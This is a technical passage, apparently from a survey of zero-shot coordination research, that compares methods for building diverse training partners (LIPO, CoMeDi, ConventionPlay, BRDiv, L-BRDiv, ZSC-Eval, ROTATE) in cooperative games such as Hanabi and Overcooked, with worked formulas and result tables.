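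Cui and colleagues measured this in Hanabi, using a simpler version of LIPO as a comparison. They trained agents partly in self-play and partly with an existing agent, reversing the reward in games with the existing agent. They then counted how often the new agents played a card that hints had already shown to be unplayable. When paired with the agents they had trained against, the new agents did this 1.14 to 2.36 times a game. ADVERSITY agents did it 0.05 to 0.10 times a game, about as often as a normal agent does in self-play through mistakes or risky bets.

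The saboteurs did better on the diversity measure, averaging between 0.00 and 0.01 points with the agents they had trained against, while ADVERSITY agents averaged between 1.94 and 9.07. But the saboteurs also failed with agents they had not trained against. A saboteur trained against Rank Bot, which favours hints about card numbers, scored 1.09 with another agent, Color Bot. The corresponding ADVERSITY agent scored 2.21 with Rank Bot and 19.84 with Color Bot, so it had learned a different way of playing that still worked with some agents it had not trained against.

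Real partners are unlikely to behave like the saboteurs, so f(π) is close to zero for these policies. Saboteurs are also hard to learn from because, as Rahman, Cui and Stone point out, an agent practising with one earns a high return only if it happens to choose the same actions as the saboteur's training teammate.

Charakorn and colleagues accept that LIPO partners act adversarially towards players who behave differently, and warn that these partners may not suit people. They still expect an agent that trains with uncompromising partners to learn to follow whatever its partner is doing. This is reasonable if the partner insists on tomato soup, since the agent can learn to make it. But if the partner gives up when the agent ignores a plate, the agent mainly learns to pick up the plate.

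CoMeDi counters sabotage with mixed-play. Some games begin with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switch to self-play without any signal to the policy, so sabotage would also reduce its reward in self-play. ADVERSITY redraws the partner at every step of its training calculations, which also stops the policy from relying on its partner's identity.

Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed-play on Balance Beam, where two players move along a line of five places and earn a reward for landing on the same one. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games, which ended the game with a large penalty. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, this stopped. The new convention's average score with the first convention rose from −0.392 to 0.200, which made it less diverse as measured by incompatibility. But its score with a hand-written test partner unlike the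 first convention also rose, from 1.128 to 1.384.

### Specialised partners and overfitted ones

Even without sabotage, a partner may depend too heavily on its training teammate. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, therefore measure a population's diversity, specialisation and overfitting separately. They choose some characteristic X of a game, such as which soup the players serve. Diversity is the entropy of X over all the population's games, H(X). Specialisation is −H(X | partner), where H(X | partner) is the average entropy of X within each partner's own games. The two add up to the mutual information between X and the partner's identity:

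I(X; partner) = H(X) − H(X | partner).

The calculation is the same as for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but it uses a feature of the whole game instead of single actions. Two cooks who each make onion soup in half their games and tomato soup in the rest have a diversity of 1 bit, as do an onion specialist and a tomato specialist. But specialisation is −1 for the all-rounders and 0 for the specialists. An all-rounder may switch to onions whenever the agent does, so the agent can succeed without learning to help with tomatoes. It has to learn this to succeed with the tomato specialist.

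*Diversity Is Not All You Need* finds that cross-play minimisation produces diverse and specialised partners, which supports Charakorn and colleagues' earlier case for uncompromising partners. But these partners are also overfitted, which makes them less useful for training. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning or supervised learning to extract their diverse and specialised behaviour into a new population without the overfitting. One of these methods is called SpecTRL. Charakorn and colleagues report that the new populations produced more robust agents than the original ones did.

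Mixed-play reduces overfitting too, but Charakorn and colleagues warn that partners might lose their specialisation. Balance Beam gives a small example of this risk. When Sarkar and colleagues raised the mixed-play weight from 0.5 to 1, the new convention scored perfectly with the first in 24% of their games by following the same path.

The scores, like event counts, depend on which characteristic the developer chooses. If X is the route to the onions, a population can score highly on both diversity and specialisation even if its partners differ only superficially.

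### Partners who know more than one convention

Methods that reward self-play and penalise cross-play favour partners who hold to one convention, but real partners may know several. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) illustrates this with a kitchen where most chefs can chop and sauté but only some can use a specialised tool. A newcomer can follow the existing division of work, or try to change it if the others can adapt.

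Suppose convention A gives a reward of 1 and convention B gives 0.5. One partner always uses B, while another starts with B but switches to A if the agent does. The agent does best by using B with the rigid partner and leading the flexible one to A. An agent that has practised only with rigid partners will probably use B with both. LIPO would be unlikely to add the flexible partner, because that partner does well with teams that use either convention and so has a high cross-play return.

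ConventionPlay builds its training population in three stages:

1. It trains 30 or 40 partners separately by self-play and pairs all of them with each other. It then groups partners with similar patterns of returns, and treats each group as a convention.
2. It trains flexible partners. Each one learns to play with a chosen subset of the conventions, ranging from two to all but one, so none of them can follow every convention.
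3. It trains the agent with both the rigid partners and the flexible ones. The agent has to find out what its partner can do and steer it towards the best convention available.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method on Point Mass Rendezvous with six landmarks and on two other games. In the Matrix Game, two players try to choose the same action out of eight over 20 rounds. In Task-Relay, they build an object together by following one of five manufacturing paths. The table gives average returns, as a percentage of each game's range, in the versions where every convention has a different reward. The averages can't reach 100 because many partners can't follow the best convention. In the CoMeDi column, the agent trains with CoMeDi's partners but has the same kind of network as the other agents. In the ConventionPlay column, the partners are grouped by spectral clustering.

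| Game and test partners | Fictitious Co-Play | LIPO | CoMeDi | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix Game, rigid | 37.4 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 36.6 |
| Matrix Game, flexible | 24.0 | 33.5 | 33.3 | 52.6 |
| Point Mass Rendezvous, rigid | 56.5 | 47.2 | 37.8 | 60.6 |
| Point Mass Rendezvous, flexible | 53.7 | 47.6 | 39.3 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay, rigid | 38.9 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay, flexible | 14.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 53.7 |

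ConventionPlay has the highest return with flexible partners in all three games. Its advantage is largest in Task-Relay, where agents that have learned only to follow can get stuck with a flexible partner because each waits for the other to commit to a path. This can happen even when every path gives the same reward. In that version of the game, LIPO's agent averaged 74.1 with rigid partners and 7.7 with flexible ones, although Fictitious Co-Play's agent averaged 82.7 with flexible partners.

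Trying to lead takes an agent extra time and can lower its score when the partner can't follow. With a rigid partner in the Matrix Game, ConventionPlay's agent spent three to six rounds testing alternatives, while most other agents settled within one to three. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with rigid partners at 0–5% when conventions have different rewards. The loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some paths have higher rewards than others, with ConventionPlay averaging 74.3 and the best competing method 81.3.

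The comparison favours ConventionPlay in some ways. The flexible test partners in the table came from the same sampling procedure as its training partners, though from a separate set of policies. LIPO also had fewer partners. In Task-Relay it had five, while ConventionPlay had 30 rigid partners plus flexible ones. In a test with hand-coded flexible partners, which avoids the shared procedure, ConventionPlay still led Fictitious Co-Play clearly in Task-Relay (58.6 to 24.8), but only narrowly in the Matrix Game (17.2 to 14.9). All the test partners were programs, so the results don't establish how often people can be led to a better convention.

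Sriraman and colleagues also tried to correct for conventions that self-play finds too often. They built a matrix game with four equally rewarding conventions, one of which was much easier to discover, and most training partners settled on it. Sampling each convention equally often during training raised the agent's return by up to 40%. They assumed that partners were equally likely to follow any convention, and their test partners were spread evenly across the four. If most deployment partners also used the easiest convention, the original training population would have been closer to the right mix.

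## What does best-response diversity measure?

A developer needs to know whether one agent could play well with two different partners, so measures of best-response diversity compare the best responses to each partner. Pairing the partners with each other shows only whether they are compatible. Rahman and colleagues designed the BRDiv score, which depends on how well the best response to one partner works with the others. In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues choose partners for testing agents using the BR-Div determinant, which depends on what the best responses do during a game.

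### The BRDiv score

Take a population of K partners, p_1 to p_K, and let b_j be a best response to p_j. Playing every partner with every response gives a K × K matrix of returns:

C_ij = J(b_j, p_i).

Each entry on the diagonal is a partner's return with its own best response. The other entries show what happens when a partner plays with a response meant for somebody else. The score is

BRDiv = Σ_i C_ii + Σ_{i≠j} (C_ii − C_ij) + Σ_{i≠j} (C_ii − C_ji).

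The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, is high when every partner can do well with someone. C_ii − C_ij is what partner i loses by playing with the response to partner j. C_ii − C_ji is the difference between what response i earns with its own partner and what it earns with partner j. Collecting the terms gives

BRDiv = (2K − 1) Σ_i C_ii − 2 Σ_{i≠j} C_ij.

In the two-room game, the best response to both P1 and P2 is to go to room A. All four entries of their matrix are 1, so the trace is 2, all the gaps are 0, and the pair scores 2. P3 goes to room B, so the response to P1 earns nothing with P3, and the response to P3 earns nothing with P1. The trace for P1 and P3 is again 2, but each sum of gaps adds 2, so the pair scores 6. P2 and P3 also score 6, so BRDiv correctly ranks the pair P1 and P2 last.

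The score also handles the slow cook from the earlier example better. Two identical quick cooks each make 12 soups with any quick partner, so their matrix contains only 12s and they score 3 × 24 − 2 × 24 = 24. If the slow cook replaces one of them, the best response to the slow cook makes 10 soups with that cook, while the best response to the quick cook makes only 8 with the slow cook. If the best response to the slow cook makes 11 with the quick cook, the score is 3 × 22 − 2 × (8 + 11) = 28, so the slow cook is a better addition than the duplicate. LIPO, which paired the cooks with each other, ranked the duplicate higher.

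Rahman and colleagues train K partners and K responses at the same time, each with its own neural network, while another network predicts the return of every pairing. They train each partner and each response to raise the BRDiv score.

### When a partner has several best responses

The matrix contains one response for each partner, but a partner may have many best responses, and the score can depend on which one training finds. For example, an agent can serve both the left-counter cook and the right-counter cook from the middle counter. If a full return counts as 1 and training finds this response for each cook, the pair scores 2. If training instead finds a left-counter response for one cook and a right-counter response for the other, the pair scores 6, even though the cooks still differ only superficially.

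BRDiv training favours the higher score. A response that uses the middle counter loses points for working with the other cook, so training pushes the responses to become less compatible than they need to be. A response can even raise its score by doing slightly worse with its own partner. In a population of two, a response that gets 0.1 less with its own partner loses 0.3 points, but its score still rises overall if its return with the other partner falls by more than 0.15. An agent that later trains with the two cooks can still discover the middle counter, but one of the places in its training population has gone to a redundant partner.

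Training can also stop before it finds a best response. Suppose the response to P3 enters room B in only half its games and room A in the rest. It earns 0.5 with P3 and 0.5 with P1, and the score for P1 and P3 drops from 6 to 3.5, although the partners haven't changed. Such an error is sometimes visible in the matrix. If a partner earns more with another partner's response than with its own, its own response can't be the best one.

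### What the first experiments found

Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in Cooperative Reaching, Level-Based Foraging and Simple Cooking, with populations of four, six and eight partners. In Simple Cooking, two chefs chop a tomato, blend a carrot, put both on a plate and serve it. The chefs move around a ring of ten spaces, can't share a space, and can pass things over a table in the middle. Chopping, blending, plating and serving each earn a reward of 0.25.

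The experiments compared BRDiv with Any-Play, five versions of TrajeDi with different amounts of action discounting, and a method that trained partners independently, with no reward for diversity. Each method produced populations from five random seeds. An agent trained on each population then played with two groups of unfamiliar partners. One group followed hand-written rules, such as walking to the nearest corner. The other came from all the generation methods, including runs with different seeds.

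BRDiv's agents had significantly higher overall returns with both groups in Cooperative Reaching and Level-Based Foraging. But in Cooperative Reaching, other methods did at least as well with a partner who walks towards the agent and with one who heads for the corner nearest the agent. Like the flexible partners in ConventionPlay, these partners suit an agent that leads.

Populations with higher BRDiv scores also tended to train better agents. The correlation between the score and the agents' return with hand-written partners was 0.77 in Cooperative Reaching and 0.80 in Level-Based Foraging, so differences in score account for roughly 60% of the variation in return. Some populations from the other methods had high BRDiv scores by chance. Others contained several partners that walked to the same corner, and the agents trained on them did worse.

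These two games suit the score particularly well. The hand-written partners in Level-Based Foraging differ mainly in their collecting order. Each of the six orders needs its own response, and the population holds six partners, so a population with a high BRDiv score will look much like the evaluation partners. The correlations show that the score can detect missing conventions when partners differ in their conventions, but not how well it works when they differ in other ways.

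### Partners who are bad at the game

Simple Cooking is such a case. Many of its hand-written partners can do only part of the job, such as preparing ingredients or delivering the dish, and BRDiv's agents earned less with them than agents trained by some of the other methods.

Rahman and colleagues trace this to the skill of the training partners. Paired with their own best responses, BRDiv's partners finished the dish in 17–20 steps, Any-Play's in 30–35, and those from the three TrajeDi versions with intermediate discounting in 53–233. Some of these slower partners kept putting an item on a counter and picking it up again, or stopped working. An agent that had practised with them was more ready to finish the dish alone.

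The formula explains why BRDiv produces few partners like this. Each extra point that a partner earns with its own response adds 2K − 1 points to the score, or 15 in a population of eight. A partner who dawdles therefore lowers the score, unless dawdling also makes it much less compatible with the other responses. The population with the slow cook scored higher than the one with an exact duplicate, but one with a quick cook who needed a different response would have scored higher than both.

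Rahman and colleagues argue that very poor partners are rare in practice, because ad hoc teamwork normally assumes that teammates can reach some minimum return. This argument is reasonable for agents that other developers have trained and tested, but weaker for people. Rahman and colleagues note that players in a casual football game range from amateurs to near-professionals. Two strikers may want the same kind of pass, but an agent has to play differently if one of them usually loses the ball.

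### The minimum coverage set

The BRDiv score has no natural target, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a population is complete. Rahman, Cui and Stone supply a target, the minimum coverage set. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner in the game. It is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response.

An ideal training population has at least one partner for each policy in a set that contains a best response to every possible deployment partner, so the agent has to learn all of those policies. The population's coverage is then 1 for any mix of deployment partners. The agent still has to work out which response to use with each partner.

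The minimum coverage set can be small even when the number of possible partners is very large. In Cooperative Reaching, the two players can occupy 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of squares, and each player has five actions. There are therefore 5^625 fixed rules for choosing an action from the players' positions, a number with 437 digits. Rahman, Cui and Stone give a minimum coverage set of four policies, one for each corner.

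In principle, a developer can reduce a finite coverage set to a minimum coverage set by checking each policy in it. The developer can remove a policy if, for each possible partner, another policy in the set earns more with that partner. In most games, the set is far too large to check this way, or the developer has no finite coverage set to start with.

A minimum coverage set is not always the smallest possible coverage set. If the cooks at the left and right counters were the only possible partners, a response for each counter would form a minimum coverage set, because removing either response would leave one cook without a best response. But the middle-counter response would also form a minimum coverage set by itself, because it is a best response to both cooks.

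Covering every possible partner can also make the set impractically large. Suppose a partner cooperates only if the agent begins with the right sequence of ten left or right moves. There are 1,024 such partners, one for each sequence, and each needs a different response. Rahman, Cui and Stone don't want to exclude saboteurs in general, since a real teammate might behave like one. A developer who agrees with them may need most of the population to cover partners the agent will almost certainly never meet.

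When the set is larger than the training budget, the guarantee no longer holds and the developer has to choose which policies to include. Rahman, Cui and Stone look for K policies from the set, preferring those that earn high returns. In Cooperative Reaching, a developer who can include only two partners would therefore choose the two corners worth 1. That population had a coverage of 0.7 in the earlier example, but its coverage would be only 0.3 if 70% of deployment partners went to the corners worth 0.75.

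### Setting a limit on incompatibility

L-BRDiv, the method that Rahman, Cui and Stone built around this idea, trains K partners and K responses to maximise

Σ_i J(b_i, p_i)

subject to two conditions for every pair i ≠ j:

- J(b_j, p_i) + τ ≤ J(b_i, p_i), so each partner earns more with its own response than with any other;
- J(b_i, p_j) + τ ≤ J(b_i, p_i), so each response earns more with its own partner than with any other.

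The margin τ is a small positive number that rules out duplicates. Widening a gap beyond τ brings no further benefit, whereas the BRDiv score keeps rising as partners become more incompatible.

A version of Cooperative Reaching called Weighted Cooperative Reaching shows why this matters. The reward depends on the pair of corners that the players reach:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
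| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A population with one partner for each corner has this table as its matrix. The trace is 36, the other entries add up to 48, and the BRDiv score is 7 × 36 − 2 × 48 = 156. With two partners who go to A and two who go to B, the trace rises to 40, the other entries add up to 40, and the score is 7 × 40 − 2 × 40 = 200. BRDiv therefore scores the population with duplicates higher, but an agent trained on that population can earn only 6 of a possible 8 with a partner who goes to C or D. If the deployment partners are spread evenly over the corners and the tolerance is 0.1, coverage is 0.5 instead of 1.

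Rahman, Cui and Stone show that the duplicates score higher than full coverage for any positive weight α on the gaps, with 40 + 160α against 36 + 120α. The duplicates also score higher on LIPO's objective. L-BRDiv rejects the duplicates, because a partner who goes to A would do just as well with the response to its duplicate. It accepts one partner for each corner as long as τ is at most 2, the gap between 8 and 6.

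L-BRDiv enforces the conditions with weights called Lagrange multipliers. During training, the weight on a condition rises while the population violates it and falls towards zero once the population meets it. Six partners require 60 weights. The amount of computation grows with the square of the population size, though a graphics processor can do much of it in parallel.

Rahman, Cui and Stone tested L-BRDiv, BRDiv and LIPO with four random seeds in Cooperative Reaching, its weighted version, Level-Based Foraging and a repeated matrix game. They prevented sabotage by hiding the partner's position and actions, so the agent could infer its partner's convention only from the reward in earlier games. With hand-written partners, L-BRDiv's agents had significantly higher returns in every game except Cooperative Reaching, where BRDiv's agents had slightly higher returns.

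The populations followed a similar pattern. L-BRDiv found all three responses in the matrix game, where the other methods found two, and it was the only method to find all four corners in Weighted Cooperative Reaching. In Level-Based Foraging, it found five of the six collecting orders with three of four seeds, and four orders with the remaining seed. All the methods found every corner in ordinary Cooperative Reaching, where players who choose different corners always earn nothing. In that game, L-BRDiv's partners sometimes stepped away from their corner, and the agent became less decisive.

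In all four games, the researchers set the number of partners, K, to the size of the minimum coverage set, which they already knew. They also used their knowledge of the set to tune BRDiv and LIPO, choosing the value of α that found the most members. A developer facing a new game would have to guess both K and α. L-BRDiv removes the need to tune α but still requires a choice of τ, which ranged from 0.1 to 1 across the four games.

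L-BRDiv can also be stricter than BRDiv about weak partners. The response to the slow cook makes 10 soups with that cook and 11 with the quick one, which breaks the second condition. So the two cooks can't be in the same population, even though each needs a different response. This will often happen when partners differ in skill, because an agent that has learned to help a weak partner may well earn more with a strong one.

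### ZSC-Eval and its partners

ZSC-Eval gets its variety by altering what partners want. It is a tool for testing agents, so it generates evaluation partners instead of a training population. Wang and colleagues assume that a reward function can describe the requirements of each deployment partner, and they approximate these functions with the formula

r_w = r + Σ_k w_k φ_k.

Here r is the game's own reward, φ_k indicates whether event k has just happened, and w_k is the number of points the partner gains or loses for it. In Overcooked, for example, a partner may gain 10 points or lose 20 each time it picks up an onion from the dispenser. At most three events can have nonzero weights. Including r gives partners a reason to help with the soup, so they are less likely to sabotage it.

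The procedure has four steps:

1. It draws a set of weights at random and trains a partner with the altered reward. At the same time, it trains a teammate with the ordinary reward, and this teammate serves as the partner's approximate best response.
2. It repeats this for up to 194 candidates in Overcooked and discards those that can't deliver a soup even with their own best response.
3. It counts how often each best response does various things in an average game, and selects the candidates whose responses have the most varied counts.
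4. It adds an earlier version of each selected partner, saved when the best response earned about half as much with it. These versions stand in for less skilled players, whom BRDiv tends to leave out.

For the selection, let θ_i be the list of event counts for the best response to partner i. The similarity of two responses is the dot product of their lists, K_ij = θ_i · θ_j, and the BR-Div determinant is det(K). With two partners this is

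det(K) = (θ_1 · θ_1)(θ_2 · θ_2) − (θ_1 · θ_2)².

The determinant is 0 if one list is a multiple of the other, and it grows as the lists differ more in direction. There are usually too many groups to try them all, so ZSC-Eval samples groups repeatedly, favoring those with large determinants, and keeps the one with the largest.

In a pool of 176 candidate partners for one kitchen, selecting by the counts of the best responses gave more varied best responses than selecting by the partners' own counts. This is unsurprising, since the first method maximises that variety. More informatively, the partners it selected also varied more in their own behaviour and used the counters more.

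### How the choice of events changes the determinant

The two-room game shows how much the determinant depends on the list of events. Suppose each best response happens to use the same corridor as its partner. The response to P1 goes up three times and enters room A, the response to P2 goes down three times and enters A, and the response to P3 goes up three times and enters B. The table gives the determinant for two pairs of partners under two choices of events.

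| Partners | Counts of (room A, room B) | Determinant | Counts of (moves up, moves down) | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 81 |
| P1 and P3 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 0 |

Counting rooms gives the right ranking, but counting moves reverses it because the responses to P1 and P2 use different corridors, even though either response would serve both partners. The determinant measures how differently the best responses behave, and those differences can also be superficial. The BRDiv score avoids this mistake because it uses the reward that the response to P1 earns with P2, which is the full reward.

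The determinant also depends on how often events happen. If the response to P1 went up six times instead of three, the determinant would rise from 81 to 324, even though the responses would be no more different in kind. If the list has only two events, any group of three partners scores 0, because three lists of two numbers always overlap in this sense. Wang and colleagues therefore compare only groups of the same size.

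Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing events requires a thorough understanding of the game and that no list is likely to be complete. If people differ in a way the list omits, such as how long they wait for a teammate to clear a corridor, the selection may miss that difference. In two kitchens, ZSC-Eval's ranking of training methods was similar to the ranking from games with people, but this similarity can't show that the events would suit another task.

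### Scoring an agent against the best response

BR-Prox is ZSC-Eval's measure of how well an agent does with a partner:

BR-Prox(π, p) = J(π, p) / J(BR(p), p).

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as the best response. Yu and colleagues' onion-trained agent scores at most 0.06 with the script that only adds tomatoes and at most 0.76 with the script that also delivers soup.

An approximate best response can inflate an agent's score. Suppose the highest possible return with a partner is 160, but training finds a response that earns only 100. An agent that earns 80 then scores 0.8 instead of 0.5. This error is most likely with unusual partners, whose best responses are hard to learn, so an agent may wrongly appear best prepared for them.

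ZSC-Eval summarizes an agent's scores across partners with an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters before averaging. This reduces the influence of a few extreme results, but those may be the ones that matter for coverage. Suppose an agent scores 1 with fifteen partners and 0 with five others. Its interquartile mean is 1, although it fails with a quarter of the partners. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the spread of scores. Both the mean and the spread treat all evaluation partners as equally common, so a developer who knows how often each type of partner actually occurs would need to reweight the results.

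### Searching for the agent's weaknesses

BRDiv, L-BRDiv and ZSC-Eval compare partners' responses with one another and take no account of what the agent has already learned. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, criticise the usual practice of finishing the population before training the agent. A small, fixed population leaves out many strategies, and some of its members may have nothing useful to teach. ROTATE instead generates partners one after another, guided by the agent's cooperative regret:

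Regret(π, p) = J(BR(p), p) − J(π, p).

Regret is the return that the agent misses by not playing the best response to its partner. Each new partner learns to make this regret large, and the agent then trains on a random mixture of all the partners so far. The agent has little regret with a partner it already handles well, so duplicates of known partners have little value.

High regret can also come from sabotage. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its best response stays away and earns a high return, so the robot looks competent when judged from the start of the game. An agent that walks up to it can't recover, because no teammate could finish a dish in the blocked kitchen.

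ROTATE therefore also measures regret from the middle of games. It lets the agent and partner play for a while, then replaces the agent with the partner's best response. It rewards the partner for the return that is still possible, so a partner loses this reward if its earlier actions have made a good return impossible.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a game of up to five rounds. Two players earn 1 if both choose H or both choose T, and nothing if one chooses each. Either player can also choose S, which costs 1 and ends the game. When the method counted regret only from the start of the game, the last partner it generated was almost certain to choose S in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partner almost never did. Rahman, Cui and Stone, who also worked on ROTATE, had previously argued for keeping saboteurs, but in the ROTATE paper they and their colleagues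 assume that real teammates act in good faith.

They also compared ROTATE with BRDiv, CoMeDi, Fictitious Co-Play and three other methods in Level-Based Foraging and five Overcooked kitchens, giving each method the same amount of practice. ROTATE had the highest average return, relative to an estimated best response, in five of the six games. CoMeDi was the strongest of the other methods. BRDiv did comparatively badly, even though some of the 9 to 13 evaluation partners in each game came from BRDiv, which should have helped it if anything. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor results partly to its resemblance to regret measured only from the start. This is plausible, but the methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity score.

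ROTATE still relies on approximate best responses. When Wang and colleagues compared them with separately trained responses, they found some errors, but the approximations did not consistently overestimate or underestimate the best possible return. During evaluation, they raised their estimate of the best return whenever any tested policy beat it, which reduces the chance of overstating an agent's performance.

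ROTATE's objective includes a reward for partners who can achieve a high return with their best responses, and raising its weight made the training partners more cooperative. But the agents worked best with unfamiliar partners when the weight was moderate, so the most cooperative partners were not the most useful for training. The reward also doesn't depend on how common a partner is. A skilled partner with a convention that nobody uses can still cause high regret, and ROTATE will train the agent to work with that partner.

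## Do more diverse training partners produce agents that coordinate better?

In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more varied population trains a better agent in Overcooked. They searched for the most behaviourally varied population they could find, trained an agent on it, and compared that agent with four others trained on populations from earlier methods. The agent from the most varied population did worst.

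### How the search for varied partners worked

Hedayatian and colleagues used quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen ways instead of a single best one. Each solution was a team of two cooks, and its quality was the team's return. They described each team's behaviour with three counts: onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put into pots. They capped each count at 10 and divided the range from 0 to 10 into ten intervals, giving an archive of 1,000 cells that each held at most one team.

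The search, an extended version of an algorithm called CMA-MAE, repeats these steps:

1. It draws new teams from a probability distribution over the cooks' network weights.
2. It runs each team in the kitchen and uses the three counts to find the team's cell.
3. It stores the team if the cell is empty or holds a team with a lower return.
4. It shifts the distribution towards the teams that improved the archive most.
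5. It swaps members between pairs of stored teams and tests the new teams in the same way.

All the cooks started from one pre-trained network, and the search changed only the last layer. It stopped after 25,000 candidate teams.

The other populations came from Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, TrajeDi and hidden-utility self-play (HSP), Yu and colleagues' method of altering the partners' rewards. Each had 36 partners. Hedayatian and colleagues trained agents on all five populations with the same algorithm and three random seeds per population, then tested them with ZSC-Eval's evaluation partners in six kitchens.

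They measured diversity in three ways. Skill variance is the variance of the teams' average returns. Event dispersion shows how widely the partners spread in the number of times they do each sub-task:

V = Σ_{i=1}^{5} log(λ_i + ε),

where λ_1 to λ_5 are the variances along the five directions in which the partners' counts differ most, and ε is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero. Joint dispersion is the same calculation with each team's return added to its counts. The table also includes a partner-modelling score, which measures how much the agent loses when its partner changes halfway through a game.

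| Population | Performance | Event dispersion | Joint dispersion | Skill variance | Partner modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 0.51 | 8.61 | 9.22 | 14.32 | 32.81 |
| MEP | 0.47 | 6.65 | 7.50 | 16.97 | 9.82 |
| TrajeDi | 0.46 | 7.24 | 7.99 | 16.24 | 6.59 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.38 | 7.46 | 8.20 | 16.36 | 11.84 |
| Quality-diversity | 0.24 | 10.34 | 10.72 | 4.77 | −8.55 |

The quality-diversity population had an event dispersion 1.73 higher than HSP's. If the logarithms are natural, the product of its five variances was about 5.6 times as large as HSP's. This is unsurprising, because the search was designed to spread out three counts of the same kind. But the agent trained on this population earned less than half the average normalised return with the evaluation partners that the agent trained on HSP partners did.

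### What five populations can show

Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that the diversity of a training population is not a good indicator of performance. They base this on Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the populations on two measures. If d is the difference between a population's two ranks and n is the number of populations, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

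It is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. The next table shows the ranks for event dispersion, first with all five populations and then without the quality-diversity one.

| Population | Performance rank | Dispersion rank | d² | Dispersion rank of four | d² of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MEP | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| TrajeDi | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
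| Fictitious Co-Play | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Quality-diversity | 5 | 1 | 16 | – | – |

With all five, the squared differences add up to 28 and the correlation is 1 − 168/120 = −0.4. Without the quality-diversity population they add up to 8, and the correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Leaving out HSP instead gives −1, since the remaining four are in exactly opposite orders. The other measures are also sensitive to a single population:

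| Measure | All five | Without quality-diversity | Without HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variance | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Event or joint dispersion | −0.4 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Partner modelling | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Five populations can be ranked in 120 orders, and a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance in 2 of them, or 1.7% of the time. A correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would occur 8.3% of the time, so only a perfect correlation passes the usual two-sided test at 5%. Chance would produce a correlation as strong as −0.4 about half the time, and one as strong as 0.7 in 23% of cases. Five populations are therefore too few to show that dispersion harms performance or that partner modelling predicts it.

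The poor result still counts against the claim that more behavioural diversity always makes a better agent. But it is weaker evidence because the quality-diversity population also had unusually low skill variance, less than a third of any other population's. Hedayatian and colleagues explain that the other methods saved partners at different stages of training, while their search kept the best team in each cell. ZSC-Eval's evaluation partners include deliberately weaker versions, so this agent had probably had too little practice with weak players.

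Its partners also shared every layer of their networks except the last, and may have had habits in common that the event counts did not show. Another limitation was that most of the archive's cells were for cooks who did fairly little of each job, since ten ingredients are enough for only three soups. Much busier cooks shared the cells at the edge.

HSP's first place may also be partly due to the choice of evaluation partners, because ZSC-Eval makes them by altering their rewards, much as HSP does for its training partners. HSP had the second-highest event dispersion. Evaluation partners made by another method might have moved it down the ranking, which would have made the correlation with dispersion more negative.

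### Does the agent adjust to its partner?

The partner-modelling score is meant to detect theory of mind, the ability to work out what others intend or believe. The agent plays the first half of a game with training partner i and the second half with training partner j. If J_ij is the average return in these games and J_ii is the return when i stays throughout, the cost of the change is

Δ_ij = J_ii − J_ij.

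Hedayatian and colleagues average this over all pairs of training partners. They reason that an agent that has adjusted to the first partner will be unprepared for the second.

Changing partners can also lower the return because the second partner is worse, but averaging mostly removes this effect. If the agent ignores who its partner is, and each half of a game earns half of what that half's partner would bring in a full game, then J_ij = (J_ii + J_jj)/2. Swapping a strong partner for a weak one lowers the return by exactly as much as the reverse swap raises it, so the average change is zero.

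The quality-diversity agent averaged −8.55, so it did better when its partner changed. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest that it followed the same policy with every partner. By the reasoning above, this should give a score near zero, so something else was probably happening as well. Perhaps some of its partners were useful only in combination. If one cook fills the pots but never serves, and another serves but never fills them, a game split between them could produce more soup than a whole game with either.

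A high score does not prove that partner modelling caused the good performance. The score is measured in points, so an agent that earns more can also lose more when its partner changes. The score can be computed only after the agent has trained, so it can't help a developer choose a population beforehand. But it does not require any evaluation partners, and Hedayatian and colleagues propose adding it to the agent's training objective.

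### Larger populations in four games

In an earlier experiment, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) compared populations of one, two, four and eight agents, all trained by the same method, in Overcooked and three other games. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that grow back only if some are left nearby. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their goals without colliding.

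To measure diversity, they introduced expected action variation. It takes two agents from the population, gives them the same state, and calculates the total variation distance between their action probabilities:

½ Σ_a |p_i(a|s) − p_j(a|s)|.

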